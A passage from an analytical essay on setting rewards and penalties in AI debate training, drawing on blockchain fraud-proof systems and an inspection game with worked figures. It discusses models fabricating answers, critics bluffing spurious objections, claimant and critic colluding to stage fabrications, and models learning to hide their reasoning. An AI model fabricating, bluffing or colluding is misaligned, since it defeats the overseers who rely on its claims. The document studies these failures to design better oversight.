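Shoup also describes a design in which the defender answers a large attack with one cryptographic proof of the whole result. The defender then spends at most about 1.8 ETH, however many false claims the attacker makes. Proving every result in advance could cost about $14 million a year, while waiting for a dispute costs about $16 a year in lost interest on the bond if nobody raises one. Requiring full support only after a challenge can therefore save a lot of money, provided the claimant can produce that support on demand.

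These systems work because an honest party can detect any false result by running the program, and because the judge doesn't make mistakes. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explicitly assume such a judge for TrueBit, their system for outsourced computing. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes deposits without that assumption, for a platform that pays people for useful evidence. A language model judges each item. Anyone who wants to dispute a decision bids a deposit in an auction, and the winner has to write a counter-argument. The paper acknowledges that the system still depends on one fallible judge.

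### An inspection game

A critic needs an incentive to look for flaws, even if it could find all of them. The following game illustrates this with invented numbers. A claimant who doesn't know the answer to a question can admit this and earn nothing, or fabricate an answer and earn b if the fabrication goes undetected. The critic can search at a cost of s, and a search detects a fabrication with probability p. If it does, the claimant pays the critic F.

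If the claimant never fabricated, the critic would stop searching, and if the critic never searched, the claimant would always fabricate. So when F is large enough, each side ends up varying what it does, in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. This is called a *mixed equilibrium*. If q is the share of answers that are fabricated, a search earns the critic qpF on average and costs s. The two are equal when

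q = s / (pF)

The claimant, in turn, is indifferent when the critic searches a share b / (p(b + F)) of the answers. With s = 1, p = 0.5 and b = 4, the results are:

| Transfer F | Answers fabricated | Answers searched | Undetected fabrications, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 57% | 14% |
| 40 | 5% | 18% | 4.5% |

A larger transfer reduces fabrication, but it also reduces searching, because there are fewer fabrications to find. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, get the same result in a similar game, in which the checker also loses a deposit if it misses a false claim. They also find that adding checkers makes false claims more common, because the checkers share the reward and rely on one another. In their numerical example, going from one checker to twelve raises the rate from about 0.9 to 3.4 false claims per million.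 Hiring more critics to compete for the same bounty could likewise increase fabrication in a debate.

The transfer also has to be large enough to make fabrication unprofitable when the critic searches every answer. This requires

F ≥ b(1 − p) / p

Penalties can't replace the ability to find flaws, because the required penalty, F, grows rapidly as the critic finds fewer of them. F has to be at least 4 when the critic finds half of all flaws, and at least 396 when it finds one in a hundred. If an obfuscated argument has about a million possible locations for the flaw and the critic can check only one, F has to exceed four million. The claimant would also receive that penalty too rarely to learn from it, with only about a 5% chance of ever receiving it in a training run of 50,000 debates.

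A developer can keep a critic searching for the kinds of flaws it can find by planting some of them. Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that a bounty for finding errors fails if checkers don't expect to find any. TrueBit therefore occasionally forces a claimant to submit a wrong result, pays the claimant for doing so, and offers a large prize to whoever catches the error. In the game above, with F at 40, planting fabrications in slightly more than 5% of answers makes searching always worthwhile. A claimant that chooses to fabricate then loses 18 on average, so it should stop.

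Planted errors have to look like real ones, or the critic will learn to recognise the planted ones and ignore everything else. Teutsch and Reitwießner call their system's large prizes its "Achilles' heel", because people will look for ways to win them without doing the checks.

### Charging for failed objections

The game so far assumes that the critic can collect F only by finding a real flaw. But a critic can also bluff, as critics did in both of the mathematics experiments. One suggestion from the smaller experiment, which used Qwen models, is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the claimant can show that an objection is spurious.

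How large the penalty needs to be depends on the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly upholds a spurious objection with probability e, and an objection that fails costs the critic K. Bluffing earns eF and costs (1 − e)K on average, so it pays unless

K > eF / (1 − e)

With e = 0.2 and F = 10, the penalty has to exceed 2.5.

This helps explain why telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The critic earns no reward if it concedes that a solution is correct and the judge agrees, or if it bluffs and fails. K is effectively zero, so bluffing has a higher expected reward than conceding whenever the judge makes any mistakes.

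A penalty that is too large silences honest critics. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects real flaws with probability e. Even a critic who is certain of a flaw then expects to lose by pointing it out if K is more than (1 − e)F / e. With F at 10, this leaves the following range:

| Judge's error rate | Smallest penalty that stops bluffing | Largest penalty a certain critic will risk |
|---|---|---|
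| 5% | 0.5 | 190 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 40 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |

When the judge is no more accurate than a coin toss, no penalty can separate honest critics from bluffers. Long before the judge becomes that unreliable, critics who are only fairly sure of a flaw will stop mentioning it. *Evidence Markets* also proposes both upper and lower limits on deposits, but its upper limit is meant to keep rich participants from dominating disputes.

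Penalties for the two sides also have to rise together. If the developer raises F to 396 to deter flaws that are hard to find, and the judge wrongly upholds one in five spurious objections, the penalty for a failed objection has to exceed 99. An honest claimant would also lose about 79 on average for each spurious objection.

The penalty has to be adjusted as the critic trains, because the judge's error rate depends on what the critic learns. If training made the critic so persuasive that the judge upheld 75% of its spurious objections, the penalty would have to rise from 2.5 to 30. The developer would need to keep measuring the judge's mistakes on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit before using debate at all. They would test the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample and use debate only where the critic is better than the judge at recognising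 wrong answers.

A developer can avoid much of this by letting a program decide the objections it can check, such as those that rest on a quotation. Its error rate on these is close to zero, so even a small penalty should stop the critic from inventing quotations.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

The only purpose of transferring reward between the models in a debate is to change what they learn to do. The transfer compensates nobody, because the developer pays for both sides' computing whichever side wins, and taking ten points from the claimant doesn't reduce the bill. By contrast, when a court orders lawyers who cited invented cases to pay the other side's fees, the money is meant to compensate the people who paid to expose the fakes.

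This gives the developer some freedom that a court lacks. The claimant's penalty doesn't have to equal the critic's reward, so the developer can set one to deter fabrication and the other to encourage searching. The developer can also choose how much to charge the critic for searching. Kenton and colleagues don't charge the critic for private reasoning, so their critic has no reason to save effort by skipping answers. In the inspection game, a critic that could search without charge would check every answer, and F would only need to be large enough to deter fabrication. The developer would still pay for every search, including searches of sound answers.

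Separating the critic's reward from the claimant's penalty could encourage collusion, however. Suppose the critic gains 40 for exposing a fabrication and the claimant loses 10. Two cooperating sides could stage a fabrication and its discovery, and gain 30 between them. Arbitrum keeps its bounty at 1% to prevent this. Debate could have the same problem because one model often plays both sides. Ordinary training rewards each turn only for its own side's result, so it doesn't directly encourage cooperation, but a model that learned to maximize the combined reward could exploit the difference between the two amounts.

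Some legal charges would have no effect in a debate. A filing fee discourages lawsuits because people can avoid it by not suing. The Qwen experiment reinforced only solutions that scored above the average for their problem, so a fixed penalty on every solution would lower each score and the average equally, leaving the same solutions reinforced. The penalty would matter only if the model could avoid it by declining to answer.

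People can also respond to a penalty they have only read about, whereas a model in training responds mainly to the rewards it has received. Kenton and colleagues instructed a claimant to give wrong answers but rewarded it for correct ones during training, and its accuracy rose to about the same peak as usual. Announcing a penalty in the prompt would therefore probably do little unless the claimant was penalized often enough to learn from it.

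Fear of penalties can keep people from bringing sound but uncertain claims, and models may learn the same caution. Suppose an accepted answer earns 4, saying "I don't know" earns nothing, and the critic and judge catch every honest mistake. With a penalty of 10, the model should answer only if it is more than 71% sure. That threshold rises to 91% with a penalty of 40 and to 99% with a penalty of 396.

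The last figure is the penalty needed to deter fabrications that the critic finds only one time in a hundred. A dishonest claimant who hides its flaws well would rarely incur this penalty, while an honest claimant who explains its reasoning clearly would incur it for almost every mistake, because the critic can easily find them. Very large penalties could therefore teach models to hide their reasoning or stay silent more effectively than they teach honesty.

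A scoring rule penalizes honest uncertainty less. Suppose silence counts as saying 50%, and the model thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. If it reports 70%, the logarithmic rule gives it about 0.49 bits more than silence when the claim is true and 0.74 bits less when it is false, for an average gain of about 0.12 bits. The model then has a reason to speak without exaggerating its confidence, though someone still has to find out whether the claim was true.
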